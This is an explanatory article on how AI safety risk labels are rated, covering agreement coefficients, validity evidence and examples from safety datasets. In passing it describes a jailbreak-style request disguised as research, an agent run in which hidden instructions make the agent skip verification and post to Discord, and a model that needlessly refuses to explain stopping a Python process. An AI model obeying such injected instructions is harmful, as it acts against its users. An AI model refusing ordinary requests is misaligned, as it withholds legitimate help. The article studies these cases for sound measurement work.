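# Measuring the reliability and validity of risk labels in AI research

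## Risk labels, and the difference between reliable and valid

A risk label is a category or score that records whether an item is harmful or dangerous, in what way, or how severely. In AI research, the item is usually a person's prompt to a language model or the model's response, and the label may be as simple as "safe" or "unsafe". The person or model that assigns the label is the rater (many papers say "annotator"). Developers train models on risk labels, test models against them and publish figures based on them, so it matters whether the labels can be trusted.

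Psychologists and political scientists, who have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, distinguish between reliability and validity. Risk labels are reliable if other raters, or the same raters next month, would give the same ones. They are valid if they record the risk they name. Numbers can show that labels are consistent, but showing that they are valid takes further evidence, because a set of labels can be perfectly consistent and still record the wrong thing.

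### What researchers label, and why

The most familiar risk labels apply to single responses. According to *Granite Guardian* (2024), people sorted 33,400 prompt-response pairs in the test portion of the BeaverTails dataset into 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violations and self-harm. Raters may also judge the prompt alone or compare responses. In SafeRLHF, as summarized in *PAM* (2025), raters compared two responses to the same prompt. Such a comparison can show which response is safer without showing that either is safe.

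AI agents carry out tasks over many steps with software tools, so the items to be labelled need to be longer. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) labels whole runs, because the danger often builds up across steps and isn't visible in any single response. Its dataset holds 503 safe and 497 unsafe runs, and each unsafe run is also labelled with where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong and what harm followed. In *Risky-Bench* (2026), raters read about 1,750 records of agents at work and marked each one unsafe if the agent violated one stated safety rule, so "unsafe" has a narrower meaning there than in *ATBench*. Compilers of incident databases label reports of harm from AI systems by type and severity.

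Developers use much of this labelling for training. They use comparisons between responses to steer a model towards harmless answers, and safe/unsafe labels to train safety filters, which screen a chat system's inputs and outputs. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) trained such a filter on 86,759 labelled items, and the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards) from 79.8% to 2.4%. A filter trained this way can also learn any errors in the labels.

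Other labels go into benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, note that developers cite benchmark scores in the documents they publish about their models, auditors rely on the scores when advising on deployment, and the scores increasingly enter regulatory frameworks such as the EU AI Act.

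For statistics on harm, the choice of items matters as much as the labelling. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks, and Impacts* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) describes all such tasks as measuring the amount of a concept in instances from a population. Suppose a company wants to know the prevalence of stereotyping in its search assistant, meaning the share of answers in ordinary use that truly contain it. It needs a sample of answers from ordinary use. If it instead takes answers from red teaming, where testers try to provoke bad answers, it will vastly overestimate the prevalence, however careful the raters are.

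### One response, from concept to score

Rao and colleagues also built a test set and published the instructions their raters saw, so readers can follow a response from start to finish. The instructions include a worked example in which a user's friend has received an abusive email. The user tells the model that it is assisting research on hate-speech detection and asks for a story that includes similar emails for the friend to send back. The model writes a story about an alien stranded on Earth and includes the hate mail that humans send it.

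The everyday idea of harm is too loose to settle whether that response is harmful, so Rao and colleagues wrote a definition. It covers discriminatory, hateful or explicit language; malicious uses such as fraud; misinformation; breaches of privacy or copyright; and anything else a rater considers harmful by common sense. Raters then judge separately whether the prompt is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. They may also answer "unsure". Under the instructions, raters should label the alien story's prompt and response harmful and the response not a refusal, even though the frame is fictional.

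The raters came from Prolific, an online marketplace for study participants, and had to match the researchers' answers at least 80% of the time in a screening task. Three raters independently labelled each of 1,725 pairs of prompt and response. The majority answer became the reference label, which researchers treat as correct when checking other labels (many papers call it "gold" or "ground truth"). Rao and colleagues dropped items on which no two raters agreed, which was possible because raters could answer "unsure". They then ran GPT-4 on the set and inspected by hand the items on which its answer differed from the majority's.

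Most readers see a single number. On response harm, the WildGuard filter scores 75.4 out of 100 on F1, and GPT-4 scores 77.3. F1 combines the share of a filter's alarms that are right with the share of harmful responses that it catches. An answer counts as right if it matches the majority of three people. The score does not reflect whether the three were unanimous or split two to one, because a majority vote discards the label distribution, which is the full spread of raters' answers on an item.

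The final labels leave out a fair amount of disagreement among raters. Rao and colleagues report agreement coefficients of 0.72 for refusal, 0.55 for prompt harm and 0.50 for response harm. The coefficient compares the observed agreement among raters with the agreement expected by chance. Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which describe nine kinds of response to separate refusal from compliance but give only broad headings for harm and otherwise rely on common sense.

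### Four levels of measurement

*Position: Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) divides this process into four levels. It adapts the scheme from *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001), which developed it for political scientists working with contested concepts such as democracy.

| Level | Meaning | In the WildGuard test set |
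|---|---|---|
| Background concept | All the meanings that people attach to the concept | Everything that people might call a harmful response |
| Systematized concept | One explicit definition, tied to things that a person can observe | The listed kinds of harmful content, plus the common-sense clause |
| Measurement instruments | The procedures and materials that produce the measurements | Raters, instructions, answer options, majority vote |
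| Measurements | The resulting labels or scores | "Harmful" for a response such as the alien story |

Wallach and colleagues argue that AI researchers often jump from the first level to the third. They illustrate the missing step with text that demeans social groups. A definition based on "offensive associations" still leaves too much open, so they would choose particular groups, consult research in linguistics and psychology, and identify patterns that a rater can look for, such as text that equates a group with an animal or a disease. The measurement for a given output is then the number of such patterns in it. When researchers skip this step, raters have to interpret the concept themselves. In two widely used stereotype benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, each crowdworker had to decide whether a factually true generalization about a group counts as a stereotype. By this standard, WildGuard's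 definition of refusal is well systematized, but its common-sense clause for harm is not.

The third level, the scorer, can change results a lot by itself. A scorer is the whole procedure that turns a response into a score: the raters or judge model (an AI model used as a rater), the instructions, the scale and the cut-off. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran the same responses through five published scorers. One marked 97% of the responses as unsafe, while the other four marked between 12% and 45%.

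Keeping the levels apart also separates two easily confused disputes, one over what harm is and one over whether the instrument measures it. Adcock and Collier would test scores only against the systematized concept and treat disputes over the background concept as a separate matter. Wallach and colleagues also test whether the systematized concept fits the background concept. Testing both is safer for risk labels, because raters could perfectly apply a definition that covers only hateful language and still give a "safe" label to a response that helps a fraudster.

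### Consistent and wrong

Harmfulness is a construct, an attribute that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of socioeconomic status, which researchers infer from income, education or occupation. Each choice of measure brings its own assumptions. A rater likewise infers harmfulness from visible features of the text, such as an insult or a usable set of instructions.

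Reliability is how far repeated labelling, by other raters or at another time, gives the same result. Validity is how far evidence supports reading a label or score as a measure of its construct. The difference is easiest to see in the arithmetic of error. Jacobs and Wallach begin with a ruler, where each reading of a person's height is the true height plus some error. If the error has a constant part and a random part, then

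$$x_n = h + b + e_n$$

where $x_n$ is the nth reading, $h$ the true height, $b$ the constant bias and $e_n$ the random error. Independent random errors that centre on zero tend to cancel in an average. With nine readings, the typical random error of the average is a third of that of a single reading. The bias $b$ survives any number of readings. It may also differ between groups: on dating websites, men overstate their height more often than women do, and by more. Extra raters help in the same limited way. They dilute one person's lapse of attention and do nothing about a blind spot that all of them share.

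In one run from ATBench, hidden instructions lead an agent to skip a verification step and post a summary to the chat platform Discord. Suppose ten raters see only the agent's last message, a polite note saying that it has posted the summary. All ten mark it safe, and would do so again next week. Agreement is 100%, but the label is invalid because the risk lay in steps that the raters never saw.

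Adcock and Collier report that methodologists disagree about whether a measure can be valid without being reliable. Some tie validity to bias alone, so scores full of random error may still be valid "on average". Others hold that large random error rules validity out, which makes reliability necessary but not sufficient. Unofficial Google Data Science's *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings* takes the second position, which suits risk labels better. A filter blocks or passes one response at a time, so labels that are right only on average still lead to wrong decisions about individual responses. Random errors in yes-or-no labels also don't reliably cancel in the total. If safe items far outnumber unsafe ones, most errors label a safe item "unsafe".

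A fair test of reliability also needs raters who work independently. Li and colleagues had reviewers check the existing labels on every run in ATBench, and the reviewers changed the failure-mode label (what the agent did wrong) on 67 of the 497 unsafe runs, or 13%. When three other people labelled 50 of the unsafe runs from scratch, their answers differed from the final failure-mode labels 33% of the time. The sample is small, but people who check existing labels probably accept some that they would not have chosen themselves.

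### Evidence for validity

The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) ties validity to a particular interpretation of scores for a particular use. A test may therefore be valid for one purpose and invalid for another, as Sireci and Benítez point out in *Evidence for Test Validation* (2023). In an example from Rao and colleagues, a user asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. One model explains how, and another declines to assist with violence. Neither response is harmful, so a harm label treats them as equal. The label is therefore suitable for filtering out harmful content but useless for measuring needless refusals.

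Some theorists define validity more strictly. They require that the construct exist and that differences in it cause the differences in scores. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applies this condition to a safety benchmark.

Adcock and Collier counted 37 adjectives that scholars had put in front of "validity". They treat the various checks as kinds of evidence for one thing, and six of these kinds bear most directly on risk labels:

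- Content evidence comes from comparing the definition, instructions and items with the risk, to find what is missing or does not belong.
- Convergent evidence is a close match with another, already validated measure of the same construct.
- Discriminant evidence is a weaker match with measures of other constructs, so that a score for demeaning text does not simply track negative tone.
- Evidence from internal structure shows whether results on the separate items fit together as the intended construct implies.
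- Predictive evidence shows that scores forecast something outside the measurement that ought to go with the construct.
- Consequential evidence concerns what happens when people act on the scores, including effects that nobody intended.

Convergent and discriminant evidence are interpreted together. Sireci and Benítez describe 178 students who took two different tests of reading and mathematics. Scores in the same subject correlated at 0.73 and 0.67 across the two tests, while scores in different subjects correlated at only 0.45 to 0.50, as one would hope. Examining a test's internal structure can reveal problems. Stewart and colleagues examined how 81 models did on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and found that a single tendency to refuse could not account for the pattern of passes and failures. Two models with the same overall score may therefore differ sharply on particular harms.

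There is no set threshold for how much such evidence is enough. Wallach and colleagues ask for more when the stakes are high, and for a reassessment whenever an instrument is used in a new setting. Research on judge models still falls short of that standard. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, find that it has concentrated on consistency. Early studies that did address validity mostly checked whether a judge model's scores correlate with human scores, which is convergent evidence only if the human scores are themselves valid.

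## How agreement coefficients are calculated

Every agreement coefficient is calculated from labels that two or more raters independently gave the same items. Suppose two raters each read 1,000 responses from a language model and flag the unsafe ones. Both flag the same 10, each flags 10 more that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 970.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
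|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Rater A passes | 10 | 970 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Researchers could correctly report 98% agreement, a coefficient of 0.49 or a coefficient of 0.98 from these four counts. The two coefficients differ because their formulas estimate chance agreement differently. When harmful responses are rare, the choice of formula can change the result from poor to nearly perfect.

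### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percent agreement is the share of items to which both raters gave the same label, here (10 + 970) / 1,000, or 98%. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs. It needs no assumptions, but it is a poor measure of agreement on rare harms. Nearly all of the 98% comes from responses that neither rater flagged, and two raters who passed every response without reading it would reach 100%.

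One remedy is to look at the flagged class alone. If $a$ is the number of responses that both raters flag, and $b$ and $c$ are the numbers that only one of them flags, then

$$\text{agreement on the flagged class} = \frac{2a}{2a + b + c} = \frac{20}{40} = 0.50$$

The raters raised 40 flags between them, and only half of those flags have a match from the other rater. (A paper that counts responses instead of flags would report 33%, since the raters agree on 10 of the 30 responses that anyone flagged.)

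Cohen's kappa keeps all the items and subtracts the agreement that luck would produce. Let $P_o$ stand for the observed agreement and $P_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing agreement measures, then writes the coefficient like this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

To get $P_e$, one imagines that each rater keeps their own flagging rate but hands out the flags without regard to the responses. Both raters flag 2%, so they would both flag a response by luck with probability 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, and both pass it with probability 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. That makes $P_e$ = 0.9608, and

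$$\kappa = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} = \frac{0.0192}{0.0392} = 0.49$$

Chance alone gives 96.08% agreement. The raters' agreement was 1.92 percentage points higher, out of a possible 3.92. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance.

Now suppose half of the responses are unsafe. Both raters flag the same 490, each flags 10 that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 490. They still disagree on 20 responses, so agreement is 98%. But $P_e$ falls to 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa rises to (0.98 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.96.

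The jump looks odd until one rewrites the formula. When both raters flag at the same rate $p$, kappa equals

$$\kappa = \frac{s - p}{1 - p}$$

where $s$ is the share of one rater's flags that the other confirms. In the first case $s$ is 0.50 and in the second 0.98. Twenty disagreements are a trifle next to 500 flags per rater and a disaster next to 20. For rare harms $p$ is close to zero, so kappa comes out close to the agreement on the flagged class.

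Cohen's kappa suits studies in which two raters each label every item using unordered categories, such as "safe" and "unsafe" or a list of harm types. It also assumes that the items are independent, so ten near-copies of one prompt do not count as ten separate tests of the raters.

### Pooled rates: Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's formula uses each rater's own flagging rate. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, uses the average of the two rates, $\bar{p}$. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* gives the formula for two categories as $P_e = \bar{p}^2 + (1 - \bar{p})^2$. In the 1,000-response example, the two coefficients are equal because the raters flag equally often.

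Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi differ when one rater is stricter than the other. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists labeled the 865 answer options in RadSaFE-200, a set of 200 radiology questions. One marked 33.4% of the options as high-risk and the other marked 69.0%, and they agreed on 59.8%. Kappa uses each rater's own rate, which gives a chance agreement of 0.437 and a kappa of 0.29, the value the paper reports. Pi uses the pooled rate, which gives a chance agreement of 0.500 and a pi of 0.20. Kappa is higher because the raters' different thresholds lower its estimate of chance agreement. That is hard to defend if either rater may label the rest of the data, because the result would then depend on who labeled which item.

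Fleiss' kappa extends the pooled approach to more raters. For each item it takes the share of rater pairs that agree:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij} - 1)$$

Here $n$ is the number of raters per item and $n_{ij}$ is the number who gave item $i$ the label $j$. If two of three raters choose "unsafe", then $P_i$ = (2 × 1) / (3 × 2) = 1/3, since one pair in three agrees. $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over all items, and $P_e$ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all the labels. Despite its name, the coefficient generalizes Scott's pi, not Cohen's kappa. Every item needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different items, which makes the coefficient convenient for crowdwork.

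Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters, gaps in the data, and categories, ranks or numbers. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it through disagreement. If $D_o$ stands for how much the raters actually disagree and $D_e$ for how much they would disagree by luck, then

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

The calculation runs over pairs of labels on the same item. An item with $m$ labels contributes all its pairs, each with weight $1/(m-1)$, so that every label counts once in total. An item with a single label drops out because there is nothing to pair it with. For two raters, two categories and no gaps, the formula shrinks to

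$$\alpha = 1 - (n-1)\frac{o_{01}}{n_0 n_1}$$

with $n$ the number of labels, $n_0$ and $n_1$ the numbers of passes and flags, and $o_{01}$ the number of items on which the raters differ. The running example has 2,000 labels, of which 1,960 are passes and 40 are flags, and the raters differ on 20 items:

$$\alpha = 1 - 1999 \times \frac{20}{1960 \times 40} = 0.490$$

Alpha pools the raters' labels. For two raters with categories and no missing labels, it equals Scott's pi plus a small-sample correction of $(1-\pi)/n$, where $\pi$ is the value of Scott's coefficient. James wrongly states that alpha in this case is equivalent to Cohen's kappa, an easy mistake to make when the two agree to two decimals, as they do here. They differ clearly for the radiologists' high-risk labels, where alpha is about 0.20 and Cohen's kappa is 0.29.

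For ranks and numbers, alpha weights each disagreement by its size. With unordered categories, any two different labels count as a difference of 1. With ranks, the penalty depends on how many labels fall between the two. With scores on an interval scale (where a step from 1 to 2 means as much as a step from 4 to 5), alpha uses the squared difference. In Krippendorff's example with four raters, twelve items and seven missing labels, alpha is 0.743 when the labels 1 to 5 are treated as unordered categories, 0.815 when they are treated as ranks and 0.849 when they are treated as interval scores. Alpha rises because most of the disagreements are between neighbouring values, which count for less when distance is taken into account.

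### Severity scores: weighted kappa and the intraclass correlation

Many risk labels record how bad a harm is. Confusing "low" with "high" is then a worse error than confusing "low" with "medium", and ordinary kappa treats them alike. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. One common scheme uses quadratic weights, which *PrivDev* (2026), a study of data types in privacy analysis, writes as

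$$w_{kl} = 1 - \left(\frac{s_k - s_l}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}\right)^2$$

where $s_k$ and $s_l$ are the two raters' scores, and $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the ends of the scale. Linear weights leave out the square. One multiplies each cell of the table by its weight, for the observed counts and for the chance counts, and then applies the usual kappa formula to the two weighted sums.

Suppose two raters sort 100 incidents by severity, and each rates 60 as low, 30 as medium and 10 as high. They agree on 70 incidents and differ by one level on the other 30. Plain kappa is 0.44. Linear weights give half credit for a one-level difference, which raises kappa to (0.85 − 0.67) / 0.33 = 0.55. Quadratic weights give three-quarters credit, which raises it to (0.925 − 0.775) / 0.225 = 0.67. A researcher who picks the weights after seeing the results can choose which of these kappa values to report. Researchers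 should therefore base the weights on how serious each kind of error is and state them in the study plan beforehand.

If raters give numbers, say a harm score from 0 to 100, the usual choice is the intraclass correlation. It splits the variance of the scores into three parts: real differences between items ($\sigma^2_I$), some raters being harsher than others across the board ($\sigma^2_R$), and everything else ($\sigma^2_E$). The single-rater form is

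$$\text{ICC}_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + \sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E}$$

and the form for the mean of $k$ raters is

$$\text{ICC}_k = \frac{\sigma^2_I}{\sigma^2_I + (\sigma^2_R + \sigma^2_E)/k}$$

With variances of 400, 100 and 300, the intraclass correlation is 0.50 for a single rater's scores and 0.75 for the mean of three raters' scores. Which to report depends on how people will use the scores. If three raters score a trial batch and one of them then scores everything else, the 0.75 doesn't apply to the remaining scores, because each comes from a single rater.

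James lists three designs. In the first, each item has its own random set of raters. In the second, the same raters score every item and represent a larger pool of possible raters. In the third, the same raters score every item and are the only ones of interest. Researchers using the third design usually ask only for consistency and drop $\sigma^2_R$, which raises the single-rater figure in the example to 400/700, or 0.57. Dropping it is harmless if only the ranking of responses matters, but not if a fixed cut-off decides which responses count as unsafe, since a harsh rater will label more of them unsafe. An ordinary correlation also ignores differences in harshness, so if one rater always scores exactly 20 points higher than another, their correlation is still 1.

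### Is low kappa a defect or a warning?

In 1990 Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described how kappa can be low even when raters almost always agree. Researchers now call this the kappa paradox. It is common with risk labels because most items in ordinary data are safe.

One camp regards it as a defect in kappa. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a replacement, AC1. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports the core of the objection: kappa's chance term can take any value from 0 to 1, when by Gwet's reckoning it should never exceed 0.5. AC1 keeps the general formula and changes only $P_e$. With $K$ categories, and $\pi_k$ the share of all labels that fall in category $k$, *High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives it as

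$$P_e = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k} \pi_k (1 - \pi_k)$$

For two categories this is $2\pi(1-\pi)$. In the running example it equals 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392, and

$$\text{AC1} = \frac{0.98 - 0.0392}{1 - 0.0392} = 0.98$$

For the same table, chance agreement is 96% under kappa and 4% under AC1. AC1's formula for chance agreement is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the flagging rate. This equals one half times $4\pi(1-\pi)$. The half is the probability that a guess between two options happens to match. The other factor is an estimate of how much of the labelling is guesswork, based on the balance of the labels. It is 100% for an even split and about 8% for a 2% flagging rate. Under this model, lopsided labels are a sign that most items were easy. AC2 is a version with weights for ordered labels.

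A practical argument for AC1 is that it often varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa in simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao, which *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites. The same paper also cites Vach and Gerke, who argued in 2023 that AC1 assumes a different model from kappa and so estimates a different quantity, rather than fixing kappa. The verbal scales people use for kappa therefore do not carry over to AC1, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns.

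Two raters who flag responses at random can still agree on most of them. If each flags 20 of the 1,000 responses, they agree on 96% of them on average, almost always because both pass the response.

| Measure | Example, 2% flagged | Same agreement, 50% flagged | Two raters flagging 2% at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.49 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
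| Gwet's AC1 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on the flagged class | 50% | 98% | 2% |

AC1 is 0.96 for raters who have read nothing, and also for two raters who agree on 98% of a set split evenly between the two labels, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Someone studying rare harms wants to know whether a second rater would find the same harmful responses, and kappa, alpha and the flagged-class figure are relevant to that. Percent agreement and AC1 mostly measure how often two raters will give the same label to a response drawn from this pool. A company might reasonably want to know this when it plans how many disputed cases its reviewers will have to settle.

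A low kappa for a rare harm is usually a warning to take seriously, but kappa can also be near zero because the sample has little or no variation to rate. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), kappa was 0.00 both for an attribute on which two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models and for one on which they agreed on all 14. Strictly, the second kappa is undefined, because the formula gives zero divided by zero when every label is the same. *Whose Safety?* (2026) handles this better, reporting kappa as undefined for a group of papers whose labels are all the same by design. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which collects AI harms from social media comments, kappa fell to 0.000 wherever one of the two raters gave the same answer every time.

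The same thing happens on a large scale in *Code as a Weapon* (2026). Five judge models labelled prompts from eight collections, and in four of these more than 99% of the prompts got the same majority label, "code". Kappa was near zero for those four although the judges almost always agreed, and the paper treats it as uninformative and relies on percent agreement. Setting kappa aside is fair here, but the high agreement doesn't show that the judges can recognize the rare prompt that is not code, since the four collections contain hardly any.

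### Two safety datasets with lopsided labels

The safety dataset *KSAFE-MM* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) tests how models that take both images and text handle risks specific to Korea. Three Korean researchers from outside the project rated 110 of its items for cultural appropriateness, harmfulness and correct risk category. Almost all the items passed, so the paper cites the kappa paradox and reports AC1 beside kappa.

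Wind and colleagues used the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, for the two radiologists. PABAK sets chance agreement at 0.5, as if the classes were even and both raters flagged equally often. For yes-or-no labels that makes it $2P_o - 1$, so it is percent agreement on another scale and carries no further information. (Bennett's S, a coefficient from 1954, gives the same number for two categories.)

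| Dataset and label | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Adjusted coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| KSAFE-MM, cultural appropriateness | 98.8% | 0.33 | AC1 0.99 |
| KSAFE-MM, harmfulness | 73.9% | 0.26 | AC1 0.60 |
| KSAFE-MM, risk category | 92.7% | 0.17 | AC1 0.92 |
| RadSaFE-200, high-risk | 59.8% | 0.29 | PABAK 0.20 |
| RadSaFE-200, unsafe | 79.4% | 0.22 | PABAK 0.59 |
| RadSaFE-200, contradicts the evidence | 61.7% | 0.05 | PABAK 0.23 |

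Kim and colleagues have a good case for cultural appropriateness and risk category. They wanted to show that the items are sound, and the raters accepted nearly all of them, so the low kappas rest on a handful of rejections. Testing whether the raters would notice a bad item would require including some on purpose. The case is weaker for harmfulness, where any two raters disagreed on about one item in four. Even AC1 is only 0.60 for harmfulness, and Kim and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the subjective nature of harm.

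PABAK is less helpful for the radiologists. On the "unsafe" label it raises a kappa of 0.22 to 0.59, which looks respectable. But counts reconstructed from the published percentages show that one radiologist marked about 85 options as unsafe and the other about 177, with only about 42 in common, so agreement on the flagged class is 32%. The benchmark counts how often a model picks an unsafe option, so its results depend a good deal on whose labels it uses. Wind and colleagues use those of the more experienced, board-certified radiologist throughout and present the second set as a check.

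Rare classes explain only part of the disagreement, because the two radiologists also applied different thresholds. For "high-risk", about half of the two radiologists' combined labels are flags, so there is no skew to correct, and PABAK is lower than kappa. The second radiologist marked 269 of the 289 options that the first marked as high-risk, plus many others. For "contradicts the evidence", the first marked 39.5% of the options and the second only 3.8%. Scott's pi for that label is about −0.13, which is worse than chance. No single coefficient would have revealed these differences, but they are clear from the two flagging rates, which Wind and colleagues report.

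### Confidence intervals and small samples

An agreement coefficient calculated from a sample of items is an estimate, and a different sample would give a different value. A 95% confidence interval shows how much the estimate might vary. Many researchers calculate this interval with the bootstrap. They draw items at random from their sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until they have a new sample of the original size. They compute the coefficient for the new sample, repeat the process about 2,000 times and report the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

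Bootstrap resampling has to match how the data arose. Wind and colleagues resampled whole questions rather than single answer options, because the options within a question are related. Their interval for kappa on the "unsafe" label runs from 0.13 to 0.31. The papers in *Whose Safety?* fall into separate groups, or strata, so its bootstrap resamples within each one.

For the 1,000 double-labelled responses in the example, a standard large-sample formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 97% to 99% for percent agreement but about 0.30 to 0.68 for kappa. Kappa's interval is wider because kappa depends almost entirely on the 30 responses that someone flagged, so its uncertainty is that of a sample of about 30.

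Kappa varies much more between smaller samples, even if the raters' habits stay the same. If the team has only 100 of these responses labelled twice, the sample will contain, on average, one response that both raters flag and two on which they differ. In about 37% of such samples, there is no response that both flag, so kappa is zero, negative or undefined. In about 8%, the raters agree on every response and flag at least one, so kappa is 1.

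Tables for planning sample sizes can mislead when raters flag few responses. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a study of scans of artificial hips and knees, used such a table to determine that 59 cases were enough to test against a kappa of 0.50 with 90% power. At a 2% flagging rate, a rater would flag about one of 59 responses.

It is better to plan a sample around the number of harmful items it should contain than around its total size. A team can oversample responses that an automatic filter rates as risky, have both raters label them blind, and weight the results to match the original mix. Without the weighting, kappa describes a pool with far more harm in it than the real one. The second rater also needs to see responses that the first rater did not flag, because otherwise any harm the first rater missed would never come up.

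Even a narrow interval leaves out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of raters. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, points out that the variance formulas in the literature accounted for the sampling of items but not of raters. The radiologists' interval therefore indicates only how much these two would agree on other questions. Another pair might agree more or less, and data from one pair can't show how much agreement varies between pairs.

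### The same rater, weeks later

Researchers can measure whether raters agree with themselves over time by treating each rater's two sets of answers as if they came from two people and applying the same formulas. They seldom do so. *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023) observes that when they do, they mostly repeat the items within one session, when raters may remember their earlier answers.

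Abercrombie and colleagues recruited German speakers fluent in English and asked them to label 96 short texts as hateful or not, half in each language. The raters saw a brief definition of hateful text as language that threatens or demeans people for some part of their identity, such as gender or ethnicity. Two to eight weeks later, they labelled the same texts again, half of them now in the other language. Twenty-two people completed both rounds and passed all the attention checks.

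They repeated their own earlier label 74.5% of the time, with a kappa of 0.49. The change of language did not explain the inconsistency, since agreement was slightly higher for texts that had switched language (76.9%) than for those that had not (72.3%). Skewed classes do not explain the kappa either, since about 41% of the texts had originally carried the label "hateful". The 1,000-response example had the same kappa with 98% agreement, which is a good reason to always report kappa with the percent agreement and the class shares.

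Individual raters matched their own earlier answers between 20.0% and 91.6% of the time. The rater with the lowest figure probably mixed up the answer options in one of the rounds, since 20.0% is far below what coin tosses would give. Pairs of different raters agreed 64.2% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.28. Much of the apparent disagreement between raters may therefore come from individuals changing their answers from one month to the next.

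The experiment is small, and its instructions were deliberately short so that personal views would come through. Abercrombie and colleagues mention an earlier study in which closely supervised experts labelled abusive language and agreed with their own earlier labels at a kappa of 0.89. Training and fuller instructions may therefore make labellers much more consistent. The low figures still matter for risk labels, because many of these come from paid crowdworkers who see each item once.

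### Matching the coefficient to the data

James advises choosing a coefficient by the type of data, the number of raters, and whether labels are missing. His overview also rates each coefficient's sensitivity to imbalance, with kappa "high" and AC1 "low". For rare harms, some of that sensitivity is useful because it distinguishes raters who find the same harmful items from raters who only pass the same safe ones, so AC1's low rating is not necessarily an advantage. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly reports alpha, pairwise kappa and raw agreement together, because near-universal answers are common in safety tests. The table below applies these considerations to the most common designs for risk labels.

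| Labels and design | Coefficient | Caution |
|---|---|---|
| Unordered categories, the same two raters on every item | Cohen's kappa | Rises when the raters' thresholds differ, so print both flagging rates |
| Unordered categories, equal number of labels per item, changing raters | Fleiss' kappa | Cannot handle missing labels |
| Any type of label, missing labels, two or more raters | Krippendorff's alpha | State which difference function it uses |
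| Ordered severity levels, two raters | Weighted kappa | Fix the weights before seeing the results |
| Numerical scores, one rater per item in the final data | Intraclass correlation, single-rater form | Keep differences in harshness in the formula if a cut-off applies |
| Numerical scores, mean of several raters in the final data | Intraclass correlation, averaged form | Holds only for that number of raters |
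| Yes-or-no label for a rare harm | Kappa or alpha, with agreement on the flagged class and the four counts | AC1, PABAK and percent agreement can be high even if the raters flag different items |
| Nearly all items alike by design | Percent agreement, with AC1 if wanted | Does not show that raters would notice an exception |
| One rater on two occasions | Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa | Leave at least two weeks between rounds |

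## What counts as enough agreement

An agreement coefficient doesn't come with a threshold, so researchers have to decide whether their labels are consistent enough to use. Most borrow a published cut-off. The best-known ones come from medicine, psychology and content analysis (the systematic coding of texts such as news reports), and a coefficient of 0.65 meets some of these cut-offs but not others. How much agreement is enough also depends on how the labels will be used. Labels that are reliable enough for ranking two models may be too noisy for deciding whether to block a single response.

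### Where the numbers come from

The practice of calling a kappa "moderate" or "substantial" comes from Landis and Koch's *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (1977). Their worked example concerned two neurologists who sorted the same patients into four classes, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. To describe such results consistently, Landis and Koch divided kappa into six bands, from "poor" below zero to "almost perfect" above 0.80. They called the divisions "clearly arbitrary", offered them as benchmarks for discussing the example, and set no minimum for acceptable agreement.

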